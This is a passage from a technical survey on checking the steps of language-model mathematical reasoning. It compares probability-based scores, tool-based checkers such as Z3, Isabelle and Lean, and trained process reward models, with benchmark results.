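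LeCo treats the lowest-scoring step as the first error, or on some problems the earlier of the two lowest. It keeps the steps before that one, has the model continue from there, and repeats this until two answers in a row agree. To test the score, Yao and colleagues marked the first error by hand in 100 wrong GSM8K solutions. LeCo picked that step in 53 of them, a later wrong step in 10, and a step before the first error in 37. The transition score alone, which uses only the first three words of a step, found the first error in 42 solutions. The average over the whole step found it in 38, perhaps because the first three words determine what the step will do.

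All 100 solutions contained an error. LeCo's rule always selects the step with the lowest score, so by itself it cannot be used to identify a correct solution. Yao and colleagues added a cut-off for whole solutions, which they set using a sample of problems with known answers. They estimate that this sends 84% of the wrong solutions back for another attempt, along with about half of the right ones.

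LeCo improved final answers only slightly. With GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on GSM8K and from 35.0% to 36.9% on MATH. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH. Finding errors more accurately would not have helped much on GSM8K. When GPT-3.5 restarted 100 failed solutions from the step that a person had marked, it got 22 right, compared with 21 when LeCo chose the step and 13 when the step was random. A model that failed a problem once usually failed it again, even from a clean start. However, LeCo used about 80% fewer tokens than a majority vote over ten solutions.

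### Confidence over a stretch of text

Models that reason at length may write tens of thousands of tokens on one problem, and an average over all of them can hide a bad passage. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the token confidence Cᵢ over a sliding window, usually the latest 2,048 tokens. It scores a solution by its least confident window, the mean of its lowest 10% of windows, or its last 2,048 tokens. Low-confidence windows often contain words such as "wait" and "however", which Fu and colleagues associate with reasoning that has broken down. These words can also come just before a model corrects itself, so a low-confidence window does not always mean the reasoning has failed.

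They generated 512 solutions per problem, discarded the least confident, and took a confidence-weighted vote among the rest. These are the percentages of correct answers on two 2025 school competitions, AIME and HMMT, when the score was the confidence of the last 2,048 tokens:

| Model and competition | Majority vote | Keep top 90% | Keep top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 82.3 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
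| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 80.1 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 63.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The gains come from discarding nine-tenths of the solutions, since weighting the votes changes little. Discarding solutions is risky because, if the model is most confident in a wrong answer, the filter removes the solutions that would have outvoted it. This seems to have happened to GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, and Fu and colleagues call such overconfidence a key limitation. HMMT has 30 problems, so the four-point loss amounts to about one problem and the fourteen-point gain to about four.

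The method can also stop a bad solution before it is finished. The system first writes 16 full solutions and records the lowest-scoring window of each. In the strict version, it sets a threshold that only the best tenth of them pass. It then abandons any new solution as soon as its current window falls below the threshold, and stops generating solutions once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME, this used 84.7% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 solutions and scored 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the majority vote. Early stopping is where it matters most that probabilities take little extra compute, because the model already calculates them as it writes, while a critic would have to reread each solution repeatedly.

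A window of 2,048 tokens may cover dozens of reasoning steps and is several times longer than an ordinary school solution. For that reason, *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) used 64-token windows, which are closer to the length of a step. Even short windows may not locate the error. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) moved a 64-token window along solutions and found that the difference in confidence between right and wrong ones was concentrated near the end. Low confidence there can be a reason to distrust the answer, but the mistake may be thousands of tokens earlier.

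### The probability of a verdict

The probability of a step's words depends on the wording as well as the content. Even when a model puts nearly all its probability on one conclusion, it may split that probability between sentences that start with "so" and "therefore". Asking the model whether the step is correct avoids this, because the probability of a single token then gives the whole judgement.

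Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic named this quantity P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). They tested it on trivia, arithmetic, programming and full GSM8K solutions, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

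P(True) depended heavily on the prompt. Without examples, it tended to be near 50% whatever the answer. Adding twenty worked examples made it a better estimate of how often the model was right, but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. The model also judged answers better when it first saw five of its own attempts at the question, presumably because disagreement among them suggests an error. Seeing these attempts helped more with short answers than with GSM8K solutions or code.

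For single steps, many systems use "+" and "−" as the two verdicts. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, give the standard formula, which converts the two logits l₊ and l₋ into a score between 0 and 1:

score = exp(l₊) / (exp(l₊) + exp(l₋)).

Logits of 2.0 for "+" and −0.2 for "−" give a score of 0.90. Zhu and colleagues apply the formula to a model that they trained, but it works on any model that exposes its logits. The formula uses only these two tokens. If a model gives "+" a probability of 0.18 and "−" 0.02, the score is also 0.90, although the model would most likely have written something else. A few labelled examples in the prompt make other replies less likely by showing the model which replies fit.

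### "Yes" as a guide for search

RAP uses the verdict while the solution is still under construction. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, treat a solution as a path through a tree in which each branch is a possible next step. Their search, a standard algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four operations:

1. It walks down from the problem, at each node s choosing the step a with the largest value of Q(s, a) + w√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)). Q is the estimated reward from that step onwards, N(s) counts visits to the node, and N(s, a) counts visits to the branch. The square root favours branches that the search has rarely tried.
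2. At the end of the known path, the model proposes several new steps.
3. The model continues from the most promising one until it reaches an answer.
4. The rewards along the path update Q for every step on it.

The rewards come from the model. In logic puzzles, the reward is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. On GSM8K, a step is a subquestion and its answer, and the reward is r = r₁^α · r₂^(1−α). Here r₁ is the model's own estimate of whether the subquestion is useful, which reflects the step's promise more than its validity. To get r₂, the model answers the subquestion several times, and r₂ is the fraction of those answers that match the most common one. Because this repeated sampling takes more compute, the search uses only r₁ when it simulates the remaining steps to an answer.

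With LLaMA-33B, an early open model from Meta, ten rounds of search solved 48.6% of GSM8K problems, and 51.6% when the answers from all rounds were combined. A majority vote over ten ordinary solutions solved 46.8%. On the logic puzzles, where the search used only the "Yes" probability, the share of fully correct proofs rose from 64.8% to 78.8%. Some of the gain must come from the search, since it lets the model back out of dead ends, which it can't do in a single attempt.

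Hao and colleagues also tried rewarding each step by the probability the model gave to its words. This reward was essential for planning how to stack blocks, where the model chooses from a short list of legal moves, but not very helpful in mathematics.

### From verdicts to the first error

A separate score for each step does not yet answer the first-error task. One could name the first step that scores below 0.5, but Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use a rule that weighs all the steps together. For a solution of T steps, numbered from 1, they build a text in which "+" follows every step before step j and "−" follows step j. The score of j as the first error is

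S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ_{t<j} log p⁺(t),

where p⁺(t) and p⁻(t) are the model's probabilities for "+" and "−" after step t, rescaled to add up to 1. For the possibility that there is no error, the score is the sum of log p⁺(t) over all T steps. Suppose a solution has three steps and the probabilities of "+" are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. Without the logarithms, the scores are:

| First error | Calculation | Chance |
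|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.072 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.288 |

The method selects step 2. The four chances add up to 1 because they cover every possibility exactly once. They all come from a single pass over the text in which "+" follows every step. That pass gives the model's probabilities for both "+" and "−" at each step, given that the earlier steps are correct.

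Multiplying probabilities causes trouble in long solutions, as it did when turning step scores into a solution score. If every step has a 0.9 chance of being correct, the chance of no error falls below 0.1 at the twenty-second step. From then on, the method names step 1 as the single most likely place for an error, even though no step looks suspicious.

With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model not trained on step labels, this score reached a balanced F1 of 49.8 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, 42.8 on MATH, 29.4 on OlympiadBench and 26.6 on Omni-MATH. Zhu and colleagues list higher results of 69.3, 53.3, 45.0 and 41.3 for the same model when it wrote out several critiques and took a majority vote. So for this model, the probabilities lacked much of the information needed to judge a solution until the model had worked through it in writing. Gadetsky and colleagues used their score mainly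 as a signal for training a better verifier.

### A larger model's probabilities for a smaller model's text

Small models take less compute to run but make more mistakes, and the probabilities they assign to their own text are limited by what they learned in training. Chegini and Feizi use the probabilities from a larger model instead. The small model generates k candidates for the next short piece of the solution, the larger model computes the probability of each, and the method adds the candidate with the highest probability to the solution. The larger model generates no text, so it can process all the candidates in parallel.

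They tried two rules for choosing the best. With ℓ_L(c) and ℓ_S(c) for the mean log-probability of candidate c under the large and the small model, given the solution so far:

- Likelihood-Guided Selection (LGS) picks the candidate with the highest ℓ_L(c);
- Contrastive-Guided Selection (CGS) picks the one with the highest ℓ_L(c) − ℓ_S(c).

Suppose that after step 1 of the cosine solution, one candidate uses the false identity and another uses the true one. The false candidate has a mean log-probability of −0.7 under the large model and −0.3 under the small one, while the true candidate has −0.8 and −1.2. LGS narrowly picks the false candidate, but CGS picks the true one, with a score of 0.4 against −0.4, because its log-probability is much higher under the large model than under the small one. The small model's probabilities have already shaped the list of candidates, and subtracting ℓ_S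 keeps them from counting twice.

Chegini and Feizi cut every candidate at the same number of tokens, L, even if that falls in the middle of an equation. A reasoning step would be a more natural unit, but steps differ in length, and a search over whole steps would drift towards long ones, whether or not they were right. When the researchers had Qwen2.5-32B score steps written by Qwen2.5-1.5B, longer steps received higher average probabilities, even though the score already divides by length. One likely reason is that the rest of a step is easier to predict once its opening has made its direction clear. Comparing the steps of a solution by mean log-probability may introduce the same bias.

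They compared the two rules with a search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model (PRM). A method that intervenes more often has an advantage, so for each problem set they chose L from 10, 20, 50 and 100 to match the PRM's number of interventions per solution as closely as possible. The rules averaged 9.1 interventions on GSM8K, against the PRM's 8.0. The match was looser on MATH, at 11.6 against 16.6, which if anything favoured the PRM.

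With 32 candidates at each point, Qwen2.5-1.5B as the writer and Qwen2.5-32B as the scorer, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Problem set | Majority vote | Most likely whole solution | PRM search | LGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.7 | 80.7 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 92.5 |
| MATH | 63.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Minerva Math | 26.1 | 21.3 | 32.4 | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
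| AIME 2024 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

The PRM leads CGS by one problem out of 500 on MATH, while CGS leads by about 18 out of 272 on Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems. CGS did about as well as the PRM or better using an ordinary language model less than half the PRM's size, with no training as a verifier. CGS also produced shorter solutions. With eight candidates, the PRM's solutions to GSM8K problems were 80% longer.

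CGS had a larger lead when Llama-3.2-1B wrote the solutions and Llama-3.1-70B scored them, for example 83.9% against 77.3% on GSM8K, though it trailed slightly on MATH. Some of that lead may arise because the PRM belongs to the Qwen family, and Zhu and colleagues argue that PRMs lose accuracy on solutions from models with a different style. The large model scored text from its own family in both pairs, and Chegini and Feizi did not test pairs from different families.

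The PRM search did better than CGS when the writer was stronger. With Qwen2.5-7B writing, Qwen2.5-72B scoring and 16 candidates, CGS averaged 63.7% over the five sets and the PRM search averaged 65.2%. The researchers suggest that when the two models are closer in ability, their probabilities differ less and the difference is less informative. In every Qwen and Llama pair, the large model also did better on average when it solved the problems itself, so the method makes sense only if scoring with the large model takes less compute than writing with it.

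### Why the same score fails on whole solutions

The column for the most likely whole solution also uses the LGS score, but applies it only once, to 32 finished solutions. On MATH, this method is less accurate than a majority vote, and it got worse with more candidates. Its accuracy fell from 55.8% with eight candidates to 52.6% with 32, while majority voting rose from 56.6% to 63.0%.

Chegini and Feizi argue that scoring finished solutions comes too late, because the small model has already committed to a line of reasoning that no scorer can repair. Guidance during writing can produce solutions that the small model would not have found alone. In three comparisons with the Llama pair, CGS solved more problems than the same number of unguided solutions did, even when a problem counted as solved if any one of the unguided solutions was correct.

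Timing cannot explain the whole failure, because the score was also bad at ranking finished solutions. At least one of the 32 finished solutions had the right answer for 83.8% of the MATH problems, but selecting by score gave a right answer for only 52.6%. The small model did as well, at 52.8%, with a single solution in which it always took the most probable token. The bias towards longer text may have played a part, since finished solutions vary in length, and averaging over a long solution can hide one wrong line among many routine ones. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a wrong solution that reads well and therefore scores well.

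In a 20-token piece, a wrong number makes up a larger share of the score than in a longer one. The candidates also continue the same text, so the method compares a few ways of taking the same step. But it only compares candidates and never marks a step as incorrect, so if all 32 are wrong, it still keeps the most probable one.

### The probability of a known answer

A related method reads the probability of the final answer instead of a step or a verdict. *GRPO-VPS*, a training method for reasoning models, cuts a solution into segments, appends the correct answer after each one, and records the probability the model assigns to that answer. The change in probability from one segment to the next measures progress. In the cosine solution, the probability of 152 might be 0.6 after step 1 and 0.05 after step 2, which would suggest that the mistake is in step 2. This method estimates how likely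 a step is to lead to the correct answer without having the model finish the solution many times from each point.

The method needs the correct answer to interpret the probabilities. At step 2, the probability of 152 falls and the probability of 28 rises, but someone who doesn't know which answer is right can't tell whether the step made the model more likely to be right. The method therefore can't check reasoning on a new problem, but developers usually have the answers to their training problems. When used in training, it raised accuracy by up to 2.6 points over the same training without step-by-step feedback.

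### Access to the probabilities

These methods need a model's token probabilities, while a prompted critic works with any model that returns text. Anyone who runs an open model can read all of its probabilities, but a user of a commercial model gets only those the provider chooses to return. Yao and colleagues were able to compute LeCo's scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024.

Methods differ greatly in how much access to token probabilities they need. A verdict needs two probabilities at one position, so an interface that returns only the few most probable tokens may be enough. LeCo needs the probability of each token the model wrote, and self-certainty needs probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position. LGS and CGS need the large model's probabilities for text it did not write, so they cannot use an interface that reports probabilities only for the model's own output.

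## The case for checking steps with an external tool

A language model that gets a cosine identity wrong while solving a problem may repeat the mistake when it checks the solution, and it may also give the false step a high probability. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that models write persuasive text in which subtle errors are hard to spot. A program that computes cos 208° doesn't depend on what any model has learned or on how persuasive the step sounds. People who favour external tools therefore want the final judgement to come from a program that does calculations or proofs.

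### Models propose, checkers decide

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model should propose solutions and a sound external checker should decide which ones to accept. A checker is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct according to the formal description it uses. In the paper's design, the model writes a candidate solution and a set of checkers tests it. If the candidate fails, the model receives feedback, which can be a bare rejection or a full list of faults, and tries again.

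The guarantee comes entirely from the checkers, so a weak model may fail to produce a right answer but cannot get a wrong one accepted. Kambhampati and colleagues tried this approach on Blocks World, a planning problem about stacking blocks, using a program called VAL to check that each plan's moves are legal and reach the goal. With VAL's feedback, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds. It reached only about 10% on a version with disguised names for the objects and moves, because the model rarely came up with a workable plan. Any plan that VAL accepted was still correct according to the problem description VAL used.

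They also claim that language models cannot verify solutions at all, citing experiments with GPT-4. Huang and Yang's 2025 results with a prompted critic suggest that this is too strong. But the case for a sound checker doesn't depend on the claim, because even if a critic errs on only one proof in a thousand, its verdict doesn't rule out an error on the proof at hand.

A second language model is less helpful as a checker than it might seem. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls such a checker external but not independent, because its errors arise in the same kind of way as the errors it is supposed to catch. The result of running a calculation is independent in this sense.

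Nobody can write a sound checker for some kinds of work, such as essays. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) warns that this makes it easier to mistake a model for a competent critic, since there is nothing to compare its judgments with.

### From a written step to a verdict

Most tool-based checks go through the same four stages:

1. Isolate the claim that the step makes, along with whatever it relies on.
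2. Translate the claim into a language that the tool can process.
3. Run the tool.
4. Read the result as pass, fail or unable to decide.

Step 2 of the cosine solution claims that cos 208° = cos(−28°). In Python, the check is one line:

`math.isclose(math.cos(math.radians(208)), math.cos(math.radians(-28)))`

This returns False because the two values have opposite signs. The function `isclose` allows for tiny rounding differences, which could otherwise make two equal cosines look unequal. Similar lines for steps 1 and 3 return True, so the first failure is at step 2, which is the right answer to the first-error task.

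The first stage involves choosing which claim to check, because Step 2 also states a general rule, cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Any value of θ where the two sides differ refutes the rule, but testing only θ = 90° would miss the error because both sides are 0 there. A computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas instead of numbers, avoids this problem by rewriting cos(180° − θ) as −cos θ, which shows that the two sides agree only where cos θ = 0.

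The third verdict, unable to decide, covers cases where the translation does not run, the tool cannot express the claim, or the search for a proof runs out of time. A language model usually isolates and translates the claim, so an error can enter there even if the tool is flawless.

### Looking up facts

When a step states a fact about the world, such as the date of a treaty, the tool is usually a search engine, because calculation cannot settle the matter. VerifiAgent, one of the systems that Yin reviews, sends computational checks to a Python interpreter or a symbolic algebra program and factual checks to a search engine. FacTool, which Yin also reviews, gathers evidence from Google Search, Google Scholar and code interpreters, then uses a language model to check whether the evidence supports the claim.

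Retrieval is the weakest kind of external check because a model still has to judge the step from the retrieved evidence, and a fluent but mistaken web page could mislead it. A search that finds nothing also leaves the step undecided, since evidence for a true claim may be hard to find. Still, a model with the relevant document has more evidence than one that relies on memory.

### Logic solvers

Much reasoning outside mathematics consists of applying rules to cases, and a logic solver can check whether a conclusion follows. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver called Z3, which determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. Z3 can therefore test mechanically whether denying a step contradicts the earlier statements, a question that LoT has a language model argue about.

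VeriCoT has a language model translate each step into a formula. Z3 then tests whether the formula contradicts the earlier statements or follows from them. Often it does neither, because people leave out what seems obvious. In that case, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense, and Z3 tests the step again with the premise added.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a document that grants benefits to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

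- Step 1 says that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. The question supplies this as a premise.
- Step 2 says that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Nothing so far connects birth years to ages, so the model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The step now follows.
- Step 3 says that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from the document's broader rule about children under 21.
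- Step 4 concludes that Charlie qualifies, which follows without any new premise.

A step can fail in three ways. It is *untranslatable* if the model cannot express it in the solver's language, a *contradiction* if the earlier statements rule it out, and *ungrounded* if no premise the model finds is enough to support it. The last two can be hard to tell apart. "Charlie is at most 15" should count as ungrounded by Feng and colleagues' definitions, since a person who is at most 18 may also be at most 15, but they say it would contradict the premise about ages.

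They ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles, tax law and biomedical questions. The last column of this table follows from their other figures, and all values are percentages:

| Problem set | Solutions that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 |

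A pass was strong evidence of a right answer on the logic puzzles but weak evidence on the biomedical questions. The premises supplied by a language model probably explain part of this difference. When the researchers turned premise generation off, at most 3.3% of solutions passed on any of the three sets, so nearly every pass depended on these premises. Z3 can show that a conclusion follows from the premises, but someone still has to judge whether they are true. VeriCoT lists them for a reader to inspect and can have a second model assess them.

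Feng and colleagues then gave the model the problems VeriCoT had flagged and had it revise the solutions that failed. The revisions made the reasoning easier to verify but hardly changed how often the answer was right. On the logic puzzles, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while the share of right answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two sets, the share of right answers rose by 1.4 points or less.

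### Don't Trust: Verify

A proof assistant can check claims that cover infinitely many cases. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the rule that a number is a multiple of three exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of three. A Python loop can test this rule for the first million integers, but a proof assistant can check a proof that it holds for every integer. Using a proof assistant on a model's solution first requires translating the mathematics into a formal language, which is called *autoformalisation* when a machine does it.

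DTV was an early system built on this idea. Its name stands for "Don't Trust: Verify", and Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Trust*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. For each solution, the system appends the proposed answer to the problem, as in "Show that it is 28". This is necessary because a proof assistant proves assertions and cannot answer questions.
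3. A language model translates the result into an Isabelle theorem, using ten worked examples in its prompt. It makes ten attempts for each solution.
4. Two filters discard translations that appear not to match the problem.
5. The model turns the written solution into a formal sketch, which has the main steps but leaves out the small justifications between them.
6. Isabelle's automatic provers try to fill each gap. If they fail at any step, or if something remains to prove at the end, that attempt fails.
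7. A solution counts as verified if any of its ten attempts succeeds. The system returns the most common answer among the verified solutions.

If no solution passes, the system falls back on an ordinary majority vote over all 64. It treats both wrong solutions and those Isabelle couldn't prove as unverified. This is tolerable because the right answer can still win the vote even if only a few of its solutions pass.

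Both filters guard against proofs of the wrong theorem. One checks for contradictory assumptions. If a translation requires both x > 0 and x < 0, any conclusion follows, including a wrong answer. The filter replaces the theorem's conclusion with "False" and runs the provers again. If they prove it, the assumptions contradict each other, and the system discards the translation. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a study of translation into Lean, uses a similar check and numerical tests, and reports that these caught mistakes that every language-model judge had missed.

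The other filter prompts the language model to judge whether the translation is faithful and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Like RAP, this filter uses a verdict token, so part of DTV still relies on a model's own judgement.

One of Zhou and colleagues' examples shows why the sketch can matter. Two numbers have a least common multiple of 3,720 and a greatest common divisor of 8, one of them is 120, and the problem asks for the other. Isabelle's provers could not derive the answer, 248, from these facts in one step. The written solution multiplies 3,720 by 8 to get the product of the two numbers, 29,760, and then divides by 120. With these steps in the sketch, each gap was small enough for the provers to fill.

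The researchers tested DTV with Minerva 62B, a Google model trained on mathematical text. Minerva wrote all the solutions. In the last column GPT-3.5 translated the problem statements, and in the column before it Minerva did. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Problem set | One solution | Majority vote | DTV, Minerva translating | DTV, GPT-3.5 translating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.6 | 67.2 | 71.4 | 79.4 |
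| MATH, number theory | 12.2 | 23.7 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| MATH, algebra | 33.3 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 63.2 |
| MATH, prealgebra | 34.1 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| MultiArith | 85.7 | 96.6 | 98.8 | 99.0 |

These figures are now of historical interest, since current models solve much harder problems unaided. The finding that the translator matters a great deal has lasted better. On GSM8K, changing only the model that translated the problem statements added eight points, twice DTV's gain over majority voting with Minerva as the translator. DTV also helped weak solvers most. When the smallest Minerva model wrote the solutions, DTV raised the GSM8K score from 27.7% to 48.4%, compared with a rise from 75.6% to 78.8% for the largest.

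In another test, Isabelle tried to prove each statement directly, without the sketches. The score fell from 31.9% to 29.2% in number theory and by about one point in algebra and prealgebra. On most of these problems, then, DTV was checking the answer more than the steps. Checking the answer is enough to choose among solutions, but it doesn't show where a faulty solution went wrong.

### One Lean theorem per step

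Having a model write a complete formal proof next to its solution doesn't reliably check the steps. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tried this with Lean while training a model on logic problems. The proofs passed 13.8% of the time on one problem set and 4.4% on another. Those that passed typically consisted of a single automatic command and bore little resemblance to the written reasoning.

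Safe instead makes a separate theorem out of each step. GPT-4o, prompted with examples, takes what the step starts from as the assumption and what it claims as the goal. For step 2 of the cosine solution, the goal would be cos 208° = cos(−28°). Lean checks that the theorem is well formed, and GPT-4o gets up to three tries. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, then makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states:

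- it needs no check, for example because it only repeats something;
- the translation failed;
- the prover found a proof;
- the translation succeeded but the prover found no proof.

Step 2 would end in the last state, because no proof of a false equation exists. But a true step can end there too, if the translation is wrong or the proof is too hard for the prover. When Liu and colleagues ran the system on solutions to 500 MATH problems, it produced 30,809 theorems, and the prover found proofs for 81.2% of them. The other 18.8% are a mix of false steps, wrong translations and proofs the prover missed.

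Because of this noise, Safe does not treat an unproved step as wrong. A very small neural network reads the sequence of states and gives the whole solution a score. The full system combines this score with one from an existing process reward model (PRM). The researchers had four models write five solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and compared ways of choosing one. These are the percentages of correct answers:

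| Writer | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd (a PRM) | Lean states only | Lean states and a PRM | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 34.7 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 39.3 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 87.8 |

The Lean states, which reduce each step to one of four symbols and discard its text, did worse alone than the PRM with every writer. Combining the two gave the best result each time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Lean testing whether a step is valid, while most PRMs estimate how promising it is. They also combined PRMs with outcome reward models, and the best of those pairs gained less than Safe did.

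### Proving that a step is false

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) handles the ambiguity of a missing proof by running the prover on the claim and its negation in parallel. For step 2, the prover could show that cos 208° ≠ cos(−28°) because the first is negative and the second positive. A proof of the negation means that the claim, as translated, is false. If neither attempt succeeds, the step remains undecided.

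HERMES also runs these checks while the model is still solving the problem. The model pauses at each important step and sends the claim to a translator, which puts it into Lean. To catch bad translations, the system has the Lean version translated back into ordinary language and has the model compare the result with the original claim. The prover then gets four attempts to prove the claim. If it succeeds, the system stores the claim and can assume it when checking later steps. The model receives one of the three verdicts and chooses whether to continue, change course or proceed with caution.

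On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 15 by itself and 21 with HERMES. Safe's method, which chose among five finished solutions, got 18 right even when Ospanov and colleagues gave it the same translator and prover as HERMES. On HARDMath2, a harder collection, HERMES raised the score from 25.6% to 33.6%.

A further test with the earlier DeepSeek-V3.1 suggests that the verdicts themselves mattered. When the researchers removed the trained prover and left only Lean's built-in solvers, the model solved 15 AIME problems instead of 20. It still paused and had its claims translated, so pausing and translation alone cannot explain the gain. The sample is small, however.

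*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to DTV's approach of proving the answer to the whole problem, but it also uses failed proofs. When Lean rejects a proof, a judge model decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault. A mathematical error goes back to the solver along with Lean's message, while a coding error goes back to the prover.

The system found and proved the right answer to all 93 problems from three recent school competitions with each of four solvers. Claude Opus 5 got 92 of them right without any tool, so these competitions leave little room for improvement. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad is a better test. K2-Horizon-7B, a solver with only 7 billion parameters, solved all six problems after an average of 5.7 mathematical corrections per problem. When the system discarded Lean's messages and generated new proofs instead, it solved only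 one of the six.

Even then, the solver's written explanation did not always match the formal proof. Leang and colleagues added a final judge model to look for solutions whose explanation and proof did not support the same conclusion. A Lean proof of the answer doesn't show that the written steps are sound, so a reader who wants to rely on them has to check them separately.

### What is training-free

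Most of these systems are training-free in the sense used so far, but some of them use models that other groups trained to translate or prove:

| System | Translator | Prover or solver | Parameters fitted to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Z3 | none |
| DTV | Minerva or GPT-3.5 | Isabelle's automatic provers | none |
| Safe | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | the small scoring network and the PRM |
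| HERMES | Goedel-Autoformalizer-8B | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Lean's solvers | none |
| MAGENTA | Goedel-Formaliser-32B or GPT-5.6-Sol | Leanstral-1.5 or GPT-5.6-Sol | none |

Safe is the exception because it trains a scoring network, which counts as a verifier. The training used about 2,000 solutions with known outcomes, far fewer than the 75,000 in PRM800K. The Lean verdicts that the network takes as input do not require training a verifier.

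Relying on a trained prover is fairly safe because Lean checks every proof. A badly trained prover leaves more steps undecided, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted. A trained translator is riskier because Lean can confirm that a theorem is well formed, but not that it has the same meaning as the original step.

Specialist models may also be becoming unnecessary. When Leang and colleagues replaced both the translator and the prover with GPT-5.6-Sol, a general model, the system still solved every competition problem. GPT-5.6-Sol also needed far fewer attempts to translate the problems. On AIME 2026, it produced an acceptable theorem for every problem within six attempts, while the specialist translator needed about 120.

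## The case for training a verifier

Practice at solving problems does not reliably make a language model better at checking solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in two ways: one version learned to solve problems, the other to judge whether its own solutions were right. Each version then judged solutions written by a different model, with these percentages of correct verdicts:

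| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to judge helped at every size. Training to solve did almost nothing for the smallest model and made the middle one worse, but it helped the largest nearly as much as training to judge did, so the difference between the two kinds of training may matter less in bigger models. The verdicts were on whole answers, so this is indirect evidence about checking steps.

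The other argument for training a verifier is that it can take less compute to run. A process reward model (PRM) can score every step of a solution in one forward pass, while a prompted critic generates a critique one token at a time. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that the compute saved can go into generating more candidate solutions.

### Where step labels come from

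A typical PRM is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a specialised dataset, to give each step a probability r of being correct. With y = 1 for a step labelled correct and y = 0 for one labelled wrong, training adjusts the model to raise

Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

If the first three cosine steps are labeled 1, 1 and 0, scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 give a total of −0.21. Raising the last score to 0.90 lowers the total to −2.41, so a confident mistake is penalized heavily. The meaning of r depends on the labels, which usually come from people, rollouts or automated judges, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

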